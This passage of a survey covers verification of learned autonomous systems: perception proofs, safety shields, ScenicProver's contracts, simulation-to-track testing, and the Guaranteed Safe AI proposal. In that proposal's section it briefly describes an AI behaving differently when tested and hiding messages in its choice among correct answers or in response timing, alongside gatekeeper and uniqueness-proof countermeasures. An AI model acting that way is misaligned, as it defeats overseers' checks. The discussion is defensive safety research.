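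On taxiing images held back from training, the new generator's typical pixel error was about 21% lower than that of Katz's generator, with almost the same number of parameters. Akinwande and colleagues did not repeat the taxiing proof with the new generator, and they acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the generated images to a real camera. The original combined generator and controller is still a test problem for verifiers, and Ladner and colleagues included it in the 2026 competition.

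### Blocking unsafe steering commands

Other recent work limits the effects of the network's mistakes with a shield, a program that blocks actions it classifies as unsafe. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to turn each estimate into a set of possible positions that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The shield allows a steering command only if it is safe for every position in the set. In a simulated taxiing task, failures were less likely with this shield than with one that relied on a single estimate. Sometimes no command is safe for every position, and a person has to take over.

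The guarantee holds only if the aircraft encounters the same mix of positions as in the calibration data, but the shield changes where the aircraft goes. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) avoids this problem by estimating error rates separately for each position, with Clopper-Pearson intervals. The shield computes a range of probabilities for each possible position and uses the worst case to decide whether to allow an action. In a small example from the paper, an action is safe in only one of two states, and the probability of being in that state lies between 54% and 87%. If the engineer requires at least 60%, the shield blocks the action.

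In experiments on TaxiNet and three other problems, the method was safer than existing shields, but the version with a full guarantee was too slow for the largest models. The intervals account for a shortage of images, but they don't widen when a type of lighting is missing from the data.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* also used TaxiNet as its case study. It derives conditions on the network's estimates without using error rates, but the conditions alone do not show how often the network meets them.

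### Why the figures do not line up

The main analyses examined different things and counted different events as failures. A dash means that the researchers gave no computing time.

| Study | Source of perception errors | What counts as a failure | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues | Full network, X-Plane images | Not within 1.5 m of the line from 10 s onwards | 44.8% of runs | – |
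| Păsăreanu and colleagues | Error rates from Boeing's images | Over 8 m off the line or turned over 35° | Guard lowers the probability | Under 0.1 s |
| Watson and colleagues | Separate rates for bright and dark images | Over 8 m off the line or turned over 35° | 3.0% to 55.1% over 40 steps | 80 s |
| Katz and colleagues | Small network, generated images | Over 10 m off the line | None from most starting cells | – |
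| Cai and colleagues | Small network, generated images | Over 10 m off the line | None, with tighter bounds | 51 or 3,955 hours |

An aircraft that settles 5 metres from the centreline fails in the VerifAI study and passes in all the others. The models with bands can't express Boeing's requirement, because their middle band extends 1.6 metres to either side. They also measure time in steps instead of seconds, and their aircraft usually starts on the centreline, while the simulated aircraft could start almost anywhere on the runway.

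The proof that the aircraft stays on the runway does not contradict the simulations where it left the runway in 9.1% of runs, because the proof concerns a smaller network and only 200 metres of runway. Many of the simulated departures happened at an intersection outside that stretch. However, the proof covers every sequence of generated images, including one in which the same bad image recurs at each step, which has a very low probability under the error-rate models.

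Only the simulations revealed the problems with the intersection and the shadow, because only they varied the position along the runway and the time of day and let the researchers look at the images afterwards. The error rates showed the effect of light once someone thought to sort the images by brightness. To compare the methods themselves, researchers would have to apply them to the same network, stretch of runway and definition of failure.

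## Combining tests, proofs and assumptions in one argument

The separate TaxiNet results don't form a single safety argument. To combine a proof about one component with tests of another, engineers have to state in advance what each component must deliver and under what conditions. An assume-guarantee contract does this by pairing an assumption with a guarantee. A run satisfies the contract if the guarantee holds or the assumption fails.

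### Contracts for a braking car

Vin and colleagues explain contracts using the example of a car that must stay more than 5 metres behind the vehicle ahead. The car measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and a median filter selects the middle reading. A conventional controller sets the throttle, and a braking filter overrides it when the car gets too close.

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
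|---|---|---|
| Radar | The vehicle ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide | The reading is within 0.1 metres of the true distance |
| Laser | There is no rain or snow | The reading is within 0.1 metres of the true distance |
| Camera | – | None |
| Median filter | None | The output is the middle reading |
| Braking filter | None | The command is full braking whenever the measured distance is below a danger threshold |
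| Actuator | None | Full braking lowers the speed by a fixed amount per time step, or to zero |

Behind a motorcycle, the radar satisfies its contract whatever it reports, because the motorcycle is too narrow for the assumption to hold.

Composition derives a contract for a larger part of the system from the contracts of its components. The median of three numbers always lies within the range spanned by any two of them. If the radar and the laser are both within 0.1 metres of the true distance, the median is too, however wrong the camera is. With a true distance of 20 metres and readings of 20.1, 19.9 and 60, the filter outputs 20.1. The perception system is therefore accurate behind wide vehicles in clear weather, and showing this requires no analysis of the camera's neural network.

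Refinement replaces a contract with a weaker one. Contract 1 refines contract 2 if it applies in every case where contract 2 applies, and every run that satisfies contract 1 also satisfies contract 2. For example, a sensor accurate to 0.1 metres in all weather meets any contract that asks for 0.5 metres in dry weather. In the braking example, refinement leads from "the distance is accurate, the filter brakes and the car slows" to "the gap stays above 5 metres". The researchers proved this step by hand because it involves products of variables and rounding, and no automatic procedure can settle every case of that kind.

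### Three kinds of evidence and one kind of number

ScenicProver, which Vin and colleagues released in November 2025 and revised in 2026, performs these derivations and tracks how certain each step is. For every contract it needs a lower bound on the probability that the contract holds, at a stated confidence. The bound can come from three sources:

- **Simulation tests.** ScenicProver draws scenes from a Scenic program, counts the runs that satisfy the contract and computes a Clopper-Pearson bound.
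- **Proofs.** The user supplies a proof in Lean 4, a language whose software checks every step. A valid proof gives a probability of 100%.
- **Assumptions.** The user enters a probability and a confidence, for instance from a manufacturer's specification.

ScenicProver composes contracts with the union bound. If one contract holds with probability at least *p*₁ and another with probability at least *p*₂, both hold with probability at least

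*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1

In a first analysis of the braking car, tests showed that perception was accurate in at least 92.55% of runs. The researchers assumed that the brakes work as specified in at least 99% of runs. Perception or the brakes can therefore fail in at most 7.45% + 1% = 8.45% of runs, so the car keeps its distance in at least 91.55%. This calculation is valid even if the failures are related, for example because rain affects both the sensors and the brakes.

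Both bounds have a confidence of 99.9%. If the evidence for the two bounds is independent, both are correct with probability 0.999 × 0.999, or about 99.8%. Vin and colleagues assume this independence throughout, but it makes almost no difference here. Even with dependent evidence, the chance that at least one bound is wrong is at most 0.1% + 0.1%, so both are correct with probability at least 99.8%. The number of pieces in the argument matters more, since fifty independent pieces at 99.9% each would all be correct with a probability of only about 95%.

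### Spending tests where no proof applies

Simulating clear weather behind a wide vehicle is a waste of time if a proof already covers it. Vin and colleagues therefore introduce the weak merge, which joins a contract for one set of conditions to a contract for all the others. If the first set makes up a fraction *a* of the scenes, the combined bound is

*a* × *p*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *p*₂

ScenicProver samples a scene and checks the weather and the width of the vehicle ahead. If the proof applies, it counts the scene as a pass without running the simulation. This saves time only when the starting scene determines whether the proof applies. If the weather could change partway through, for example, ScenicProver would have to run the simulation to find out.

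The second case study is a drone that flies along a wall in wind. It must stay more than 1 metre from the wall and the floor, and must keep approaching either surface while it is still far away. It estimates its position from satellite signals and from a camera combined with motion sensors. The proof covers scenes with good satellite reception and light wind, which make up 53% of the total, compared with 35% for the braking car. Each analysis had 8 hours of simulation:

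| Analysis | Completed simulations | Passes counted by proof | Failures | Lower bound for the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking, no weak merge | 3,594 | 0 | 220 | 91.55% |
| Braking, weak merge | 3,643 | 1,876 | 197 | 94.59% |
| Drone, no weak merge | 1,752 | 0 | 0 | 99.61% |
| Drone, weak merge | 1,738 | 1,980 | 0 | 99.81% |

For the drone, the upper bound on the failure probability fell by about half, from 0.39% to 0.19%. No simulation failed in either analysis, so the whole improvement comes from the 1,980 scenes that the proof covered.

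The braking results are less convincing. Vin and colleagues report that the weak merge gave a better bound in 15 minutes than testing the system as a whole gave in 8 hours. But for that baseline they tested only the perception system as a whole, and used the same proofs and the same 99% for the brakes. They also counted a failure whenever the measured distance was off by more than 0.1 metres, even if the car stayed well clear. If they had tested the complete car, they would have counted a failure only when the gap shrank to 5 metres, and might have got a higher figure than either analysis gave.

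The improvement is also too large to come from the method alone. Both analyses estimate the same quantity, the share of scenes where perception is inaccurate. That share was 6.1% (220 of 3,594) without the weak merge and 3.6% (197 of 5,519, including the passes counted by proof) with it, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the share had stayed at 6.1%, the extra passes would have raised the bound by about a quarter of a percentage point instead of three points.

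One possible explanation is that the simulated radar and laser are sometimes off by more than 0.1 metres even in conditions where their contracts rule this out, which would make one of the argument's assumptions false in the simulator itself. The two analyses may also have differed in some other way. Vin and colleagues don't comment on the discrepancy.

### Proofs written by an AI agent

The researchers wrote the Lean proofs for the braking car by hand, which took a long time. Claude Code wrote the proofs for the drone, a similarly complex system, in a few minutes. Users don't have to trust the agent, because ScenicProver generates the statement to prove directly from the contract, and Lean rejects any incorrect proof.

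The approach still relies on Lean and on the translation of Scenic code into Lean. The translation handles only loop-free code that uses arithmetic and functions such as minimum and rounding. This is enough for a median filter or a braking rule but excludes most Python programs. The argument therefore covers neural networks by testing rather than proof, although Vin and colleagues plan to add tools that analyse them.

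AI agents are also proving properties of much larger software. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, a summary of an Ars Technica report from November 2026, describes a four-week project on the Signal messaging protocol. DeepMind's AlphaProof Code found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it verified. On older versions with known flaws, it identified the flaws and showed that the protocol could not pass verification while they were present. People gave input and reviewed the work at key stages. However, a proof about an encryption protocol does not need assumptions about tyres, weather or pedestrians, which are the hardest assumptions in a proof about a car.

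### What the 94.59% depends on

ScenicProver prints each result as a tree of the tests, proofs and assumptions that support it. The tree for the braking car clearly shows how narrow the claim is.

The contract assumes that both cars move slowly, that the tested car starts at rest, and that the vehicle ahead never decelerates faster than the tested car can under full braking. It therefore excludes a vehicle that hits an obstacle and stops abruptly, although an emergency braking system should be able to handle that case.

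The calculation treats the sensor guarantees as certain. The 99% for the brakes is an assumption that outside tests would have to support, and the car's total can't exceed that figure however many simulations the engineers run.

The simulated camera reports the true distance plus a small random error, and the drone's position estimates work in a similar way. Vin and colleagues designed ScenicProver for systems with learned components, but neither case study contains a trained network. The results show that the method of combining evidence works on small examples, but not how good the bounds would be for a real camera. Vin and colleagues call both studies simplified and plan to apply the tool to a real system. They state that the bounds from testing are sound only for the simulated system, and leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

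### Assurance cases and the dispute over probabilities

ScenicProver's tree is a small assurance case. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) describes each step in such a case as a claim derived from other claims, called premises, with a justification for the derivation. Confidence in the conclusion depends on confidence in every premise and in the justification.

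Engineers have built software for this kind of argument for two decades. Rushby proposed the Evidential Tool Bus in 2005 to let different analysis tools contribute claims and evidence to a common argument. AdvoCATE (2012) automates parts of creating an assurance case. Vin and colleagues regard such tools as complementary to their own, since the earlier tools don't compute sound probability bounds from a mixture of tests, proofs and assumptions.

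Specialists disagree about whether to assign a probability to an entire assurance case. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that the radar and laser meet their specifications. Multiplying 94.59% by 0.9 gives about 85%, but the 90% is a personal judgement, and a colleague might choose 70% or 99%.

Engineers can instead count doubts about a claim. In the method that *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) calls Baconian probability, they list reasons why the claim might be false, known as defeaters, and record how many they have resolved. A score of nine out of ten does not mean a 90% probability that the claim is true. Other researchers have criticised the method as a measure of confidence. The one unresolved doubt may matter more than the nine resolved ones, and a team can improve its score by listing trivial doubts and resolving them.

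*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) puts more weight on the reasoning itself. Each step should be deductively valid, so that the conclusion must be true if the premises are, and weaker steps are allowed only where necessary. The case must also record the defeaters that the engineers considered and how they answered them. Subjective probabilities help to judge how strongly the evidence supports a claim. But according to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby hold that confidence can't be reduced to one measurement.

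*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this framework to an argument that people could not misuse an advanced AI model for cyberattacks. According to the paper, the method should allow useful comparisons even if it can't give an absolute probability for the main claim. The paper also cites a study of 19 practitioners in which at most two named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence. Two older mathematical methods, Bayesian belief networks and Dempster-Shafer theory, were named no more often.

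For a system like the braking car, it makes sense to report the computed bound alongside the list of unproved premises rather than merging them into one number. That way, if a sensor's specification turns out to be wrong, a reader can see which results no longer hold.

### Keeping the case current after retraining

Contracts can reduce the retesting that follows every change to a learned component. Vin and colleagues point out that engineers need to re-examine only the components that changed. If engineers retrain the braking car's camera network, the proofs about the median filter and the braking filter still hold, and so does the result for the 35% of scenes that the radar and laser cover. They need to repeat only the tests for the remaining 65%.

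The saving is smaller when the controller changes. A test result for perception applies to the runs that the simulator produced, and a new controller takes the car to different distances and speeds, where the sensors may make different errors. ScenicProver's rule for adding bounds also requires both bounds to refer to the same distribution of runs. The proofs still hold after such a change, but strictly speaking the engineers should repeat the perception tests even though perception has not changed.

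### The proposal for advanced AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend this pattern from cars and drones to much more capable AI systems. Seshia, who also worked on ScenicProver, is one of the co-authors. Their proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
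- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of a violation, relative to the world model.

For the braking car, the Scenic program and the simulator serve as the world model, the 5-metre rule is the specification, and ScenicProver is the verifier.

The AI system can remain a black box. In one version, it submits each action with a proof that the action is safe, and a simple program called a gatekeeper checks the proof before the action is taken. An AI that manages an electricity grid might have to prove that its schedule overloads no power line for any demand within a given range. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the gatekeeper can be small enough for people to inspect.

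Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't provide high assurance for such systems, partly because an AI system might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

They rank world models on a scale from 0 to 5. Level 0 has no explicit model, and level 1 uses a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Level 3 requires human experts to fully audit a causal model, and level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. At level 5, the specification must hold in every possible world, so no model is needed. One system can combine levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

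### Can anyone validate the world model?

The main objection is that a proof about a model guarantees nothing about the world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the rover that landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified properties of the landing software, but the proof did not cover the landing itself or a defective transistor in the computer. By one analysis, even perfect software would remove only about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions.

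Dickson considers an adequate model out of reach for the threats that worry people most. Predicting precisely whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body for years, while a leading 2022 simulation of a single, deliberately minimal cell covered 20 minutes. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, also describes the biology involved as far beyond the state of the art.

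Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection and reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over *n* steps still holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. With an error probability of one in 1,000, this bound is 99% for 10 steps but only 37% for 1,000. The formula is correct, but somebody has to justify the value of ε, and the critics think nobody can.

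A better reply is that a model can be useful without being precise. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that it only has to include everything that could happen, even if it also includes much that could not. To rule out infection by a virus, for instance, it might be enough to show that none of its proteins can help it enter a human cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it doesn't require simulating a whole body. In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro, another co-author of the proposal, suggests an even simpler rule, under which a DNA synthesis machine would make only sequences that a safety board has approved.

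The same approach works less well for human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues would have the model include a set of possible actions for each person and require the proof to cover all of them. The aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark shows the difficulty, because its result depended on how the pilot responded. If a model allows people to do almost anything, very few systems will be provably safe.

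Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that sufficiently accurate models must be possible, because an AI that can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a model that lets a dangerous plan succeed once, along one path, may not be accurate enough for a safety proof, which has to cover every path. The AI's predictions might also be impossible for people to inspect. But they are right that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a written model at least makes those assumptions visible.

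Ammann adds that a runtime monitor could compare observations with the model and switch to a backup controller when they disagree. A commenter on the post objected that nobody who really had a guarantee would need a monitor. The objection does not apply to conditional guarantees, since the Simplex designs described earlier combine a proof with a monitor for good reason. But it is a fair criticism of the word "guaranteed", which suggests more than a proof with unverified assumptions can provide.

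An AI system might also hide something harmful in a correct answer. Many grid schedules can satisfy the same specification, and the choice among them could carry a hidden message. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one, so the AI can only give that answer or decline. Another commenter noted that the time the AI takes to answer could still carry information.

Ammann accepts that the approach suits well-understood domains such as electricity grids and supply chains, and does not consider it promising for chatbots. The critic quoted above finds this frustrating because supporters discuss closed domains when asked whether the idea is feasible, but general AI when asked why it matters. The criticism is justified. In their replies, supporters make a good case for gatekeepers in front of specific machines, where engineers already know which variables matter, but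 do not show how to build an adequate model for an AI system that talks to people and acts in many domains at once.

### The state of the work in 2026

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was meant to be the largest test of the idea. Dalrymple designed it to demonstrate AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees in real cyber-physical applications, but the programme has since moved away from that goal in two steps.

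In November 2025, it cancelled the selection of a team to develop specialised AI for the workflow. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for the specialised AI went to modelling and verification tools instead. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme later dropped its planned second round of cyber-physical projects and turned to cybersecurity. Projects from the first round continue to their scheduled end.

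Ammann, who now directs the programme, also gives a political reason in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme plan of May 2026. The original plan was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind gatekeepers, but timely international agreement on this has become less likely. Ammann also notes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust depends on the specifications and surrounding assumptions, which people must still check carefully. According to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, Dalrymple, now a technical adviser, had already said in January that the science needed to rely on advanced AI systems was unlikely to arrive in time, and that controlling and limiting the damage was the next best option.

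Work on the underlying mathematics continues. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* page listed active projects on certifying AI agents and on mathematical certificates for systems that behave randomly, and several closed ones. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Other researchers are trying to learn world models that a verifier can analyse. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that build a symbolic model of their environment as they learn, and use it to detect departures from their specifications. The paper cites methods for measuring how far a learned model deviates from its environment, the kind of figure needed for ε in the formula above. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey that draws on 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe. Errors can also enter through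 observations, memory, planning or the execution of an action, and they can persist when the model updates itself. Yu therefore calls for measurements that connect a model's quality to what happens when a system acts on it.

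## The same tests in simulation and on physical vehicles

Researchers can measure the simulation-to-reality gap by running the same test in a simulator and on a physical vehicle. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) surveys 235 studies and uses the term "false confidence" for the result of a simulator missing real failures, and "false alarms" for failures that occur only in simulation. About three quarters of the studies propose ways to narrow the gap. Only 61 measure more than one of the things that can differ, such as sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. It is therefore often unclear whether a more realistic image or tyre model would change whether any test passes.

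### A pedestrian crossing at GoMentum

The best-documented track test of VerifAI dates from 2020, when Fremont and colleagues recreated their simulated pedestrian crossings at GoMentum Station, a test site for self-driving vehicles in Concord, California. For the simulations, they had built a digital copy of the site from laser scans, photographs and location data collected while driving around it.

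In simulation, 2% of the 1,294 crossings broke the 2.5-metre rule, which is measured between centres. The researchers chose seven cases for the track. Two had failed in simulation (F1 and F2), three had passed but had timings close to those of failing cases (M1 to M3), and two had passed with only passing cases around them (S1 and S2).

The car was a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, released in January 2019. A motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road on a low platform. The platform couldn't start automatically at a set distance or after a set delay, so someone started it by hand when a countdown ended.

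| Case | Closest approach in simulation (m) | Closest approach in each track run (m) | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

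Five of the eight runs predicted to be unsafe were unsafe, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Fourteen of the 15 runs predicted to be safe were safe. The exact 95% intervals are wide, at about 24% to 91% for the first rate and 68% to 99.8% for the second. They are still too narrow, because they are calculated as if all runs were independent, and the eight runs predicted to be unsafe come from only two cases.

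The simulator's verdicts were still useful for choosing which tests to run on a track. If they were unrelated to the track outcomes, the chance that at least five of the six unsafe runs would fall among those eight would be below 1%, again treating the runs as independent. The results don't show that the car would fail 2% of the time on the track, because the researchers picked the seven cases by hand. They also left out a second group of simulated failures, with long delays, that the equipment could not easily reproduce.

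M3 is the most worrying case. The car stayed 5.85 metres away in simulation, farther than in S1, but came within 1.94 metres on the track, so a large robustness value in simulation did not rule out a close approach in the physical test. The researchers had classed M3 as marginal because similar timings failed, which suggests that engineers should also check whether similar tests fail before trusting a passing one.

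Fremont and colleagues replayed the recorded data in Apollo's visualisation tool to find the causes of the six unsafe runs, which would be hard to identify from distances alone. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, it predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, its planner switched back and forth between yielding and overtaking. Better object detection alone would therefore probably not have prevented most of the unsafe runs.

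On the track, about eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and calibrate the equipment, and another half day for around 25 runs. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000 would take 29,956 runs without a failure, or about 600 days even at 50 runs a day.

### Comparing whole traces

A simulation and a track run can give the same verdict even when the car drove very differently in each. To measure these differences, Fremont and colleagues took four track runs with accurate GPS records, extracted the pedestrian dummy's actual timings and used them to re-simulate each run five times. Errors in starting the dummy therefore did not affect the comparison.

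They compared the car's trajectories with the Skorokhod metric, which allows for small differences in timing. A retiming *r* matches every moment *t* in trace *x* to a moment *r*(*t*) in trace *y* without changing the order of events. The distance between the traces is the smallest value that any retiming can achieve for

max( largest |*r*(*t*) − *t*|, largest |*x*(*t*) − *y*(*r*(*t*))| )

The first term is the largest shift in time and the second is the largest remaining difference in position. Suppose two cars drive the same route at 10 metres per second, one a second behind the other. At any moment they are 10 metres apart, but their Skorokhod distance is at most 1, because shifting one trace by a second makes them match. The metric puts seconds and metres on the same scale, so the choice of units affects the result.

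The Skorokhod distance between each track run and its simulated copy was 5 to 11 units, and it was largest for the collision run. Repeated simulations of the same run were 1 to 4 units apart. A second measure, which averages over the whole trajectory instead of taking the worst moment, gave about 0.9 to 1.4 between track and simulation, so the paths were much closer for most of the run than at their worst moment.

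Some of the causes were mundane. Apollo would not drive from the exact starting position in the simulator, so the researchers had to move the car slightly. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not accurately model a slight uphill slope.

If the Skorokhod distance between simulated and real traces is small enough, a guarantee about the simulation extends to the real system in a weaker form. Suppose every simulated trace satisfies G[0,20] (distance > 5), and every real trace is within a Skorokhod distance of 1 from a simulated one. Each real moment between seconds 1 and 19 then matches a simulated moment between seconds 0 and 20, when the distance is above 5 metres. The real distance differs by at most 1 metre, so the real traces satisfy G[1,19] (distance > 4). *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric* (Deshmukh, Majumdar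 and Prabhu, 2015) proves that a broad class of temporal-logic requirements transfers in this way, with suitably relaxed limits. The transfer relies on conformance, a bound on how far two systems' traces can differ.

The gaps between simulated and physical tests at GoMentum were far too large to show that the real car would stay the required 2.5 metres from the pedestrian. In the safest of the seven cases, the simulated car stayed 5.95 metres away. Subtracting even the smallest measured gap, about 5 metres, leaves less than 1 metre.

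A smaller measured distance would still cover only the runs compared. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore built a tool that searches for inputs on which two systems behave most differently. This is falsification with a different target, so a search that finds no large difference doesn't prove that none exists. Physical cars also behave differently each time. In M2, the closest approach ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs of the same test. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) extends the idea to systems with random behaviour, which earlier work had studied much less.

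### Hundreds of laps with small cars

Model cars make it practical to repeat paired tests many times. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco et al., 2021) used a one-sixteenth-scale car on an 11-metre indoor track, and a simulated copy of both. The camera images were disturbed in 19 ways, such as blur, fog or noise, at five strengths each. Three types of steering network each drove one lap in both environments for every disturbance at every strength, giving 285 pairs of laps.

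The outcome was equally severe in 165 pairs (58%), worse in reality in 76 and worse in simulation in 44. The physical car failed 25 (29%) of the 86 tests that the simulated car passed. This rate of false confidence is higher than at GoMentum, where one of 15 runs was unsafe, although deliberately damaged images are a harder test than a hesitating pedestrian.

Adversarial images, which attackers design to fool a network, did more harm in simulation. The outcome was worse there in 16 of 36 pairs and never worse in reality, possibly because noise in real images weakened the attack. A single factor for correcting simulation results to match reality would therefore be wrong for at least one of the two kinds of disturbance.

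An important limitation of the study is that the researchers trained separate networks on simulated and real images. Each comparison is therefore between two networks of the same design rather than one network in two environments, and some of the disagreement may come from differences in training.

They also looked for a way to choose which simulated passes to repeat physically. Repeating only the 42 in which the network was most uncertain would have revealed 21 of the 25 hidden failures. The other four were among the 44 skipped tests, so this method reduces physical testing but can't replace it.

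*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) tested two driving systems, keeping each one's software the same in every environment. One was a single network that steers from camera images, and the other detected obstacles with a depth sensor and planned a path around them. The study added two kinds of test between simulation and fully physical testing. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a physical car drives while its software receives simulated sensor data. In mixed reality, the software receives real sensor data with virtual objects inserted.

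These are the failures in the three combinations where any occurred:

| System and course | Physical car | Simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacle on a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor and planner, same course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |

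Simulation gave only false alarms in the first row and only false confidence in the other two. When the researchers gave the planner the true obstacle positions, it had no failures in eight physical runs, so perception had caused the failures. Putting a real car in the loop could correct only part of the mismatch between simulation and reality, because the car still received simulated images. It did give the correct turning radius, whereas the fully simulated car turned left with a radius 45% too small.

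Mixed reality matched the number of physical failures every time. This strongly supports testing with real sensor data, but each row includes at most eight physical runs, all indoors and at low speed. Mixed reality also makes dangerous tests safer, but it costs much more than simulation because it needs a car and a track.

### When simulations differ from each other

A counterexample is easy to check only if the simulator gives the same result each time. Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nothing has changed. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) repeated random tests in five set-ups with the simulators CARLA and BeamNG. Between 1% and 74% of the tests were flaky, depending on the set-up and the requirement.

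Part of this may come from the driving software. *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) therefore fixed the randomness in its driving software and ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each. The number of safety violations changed between runs in 31.3% of the scenarios. At one four-way junction, the car sometimes got through safely, sometimes became stuck and sometimes hit another vehicle. A separate case study with MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, found no flaky tests. But consistent results don't show that a simulator is realistic, because it can repeat the same unrealistic result every time.

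*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and programs running in parallel among the causes of differences between repeated simulations. At GoMentum, the simulator was deterministic, so the differences came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

Running each test several times helps reveal intermittent failures. A test that fails in 20% of runs has an 80% chance of passing a single run but only an 11% chance of passing all ten if it is run ten times. Amini and colleagues found many more failures when they kept the worst of several runs. However, keeping the worst run also picks up errors in the simulator itself. In one of their examples, the car inexplicably left the road, crossed a car park and crashed into a building. Engineers should therefore report how often a test failed as well as its worst result.

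The same test can also give different results in different simulators. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) tested three lane-keeping systems on simulated roads. When a search for failures used one simulator, only 47% of the failures it found also occurred in the others. When the search used two simulators at once and favoured roads on which both showed a failure, the share rose to 70%.

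This reduces false alarms caused by one simulator's quirks. The researchers assume that a failure in all three simulators is a true defect, which is plausible, but they did not check this on a physical car. The method does little to prevent false confidence, because it discards a failure that only the most realistic simulator shows, and adding more simulators does not help if they all miss the same failure.

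*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) instead uses disagreement between simulators to decide which one should run each scenario. It runs a sample of scenarios in both a fast, simple simulator and a slow, detailed one, then trains a classifier to predict when the two verdicts will match. During the search, it sends scenarios with a predicted match to the fast simulator and the rest to the slow one. It found 2.1 times as many failures, confirmed in the detailed simulator, as a search that used only that simulator, and ran 31% fewer detailed simulations. The same idea could help to decide which tests need a real track, but training the classifier would require many physical runs paired with simulated ones.

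### Learned world models as simulators

Building a digital copy of every test site takes a lot of work, and a learned world model avoids much of it. The term here means a neural network trained on recorded data to predict the next camera images from the current ones and the chosen action. The controller acts on the generated images, and the model then generates the next ones. For driving, Lambertenghi and colleagues' survey includes VISTA 2.0, which synthesises sensor readings from recorded drives and combines them with simulated vehicle motion.

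The comparisons below all concern robot arms. Researchers use world models to predict how often an arm's controller, usually called a policy, will complete a task. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) says that a world model used for testing should preserve the policies' ranking, success rates and risks.

World models now rank robot policies well. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared predicted and physical success rates for six policies, with 90 matched sessions per policy, and found a correlation of 0.983. The world model received the first image and the policy's sequence of actions, so errors in the generated images could not affect those actions. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a harder test, in which eight policies had to react to the generated images. Their ranking still closely matched the one from physical trials, and the match improved with more trials.

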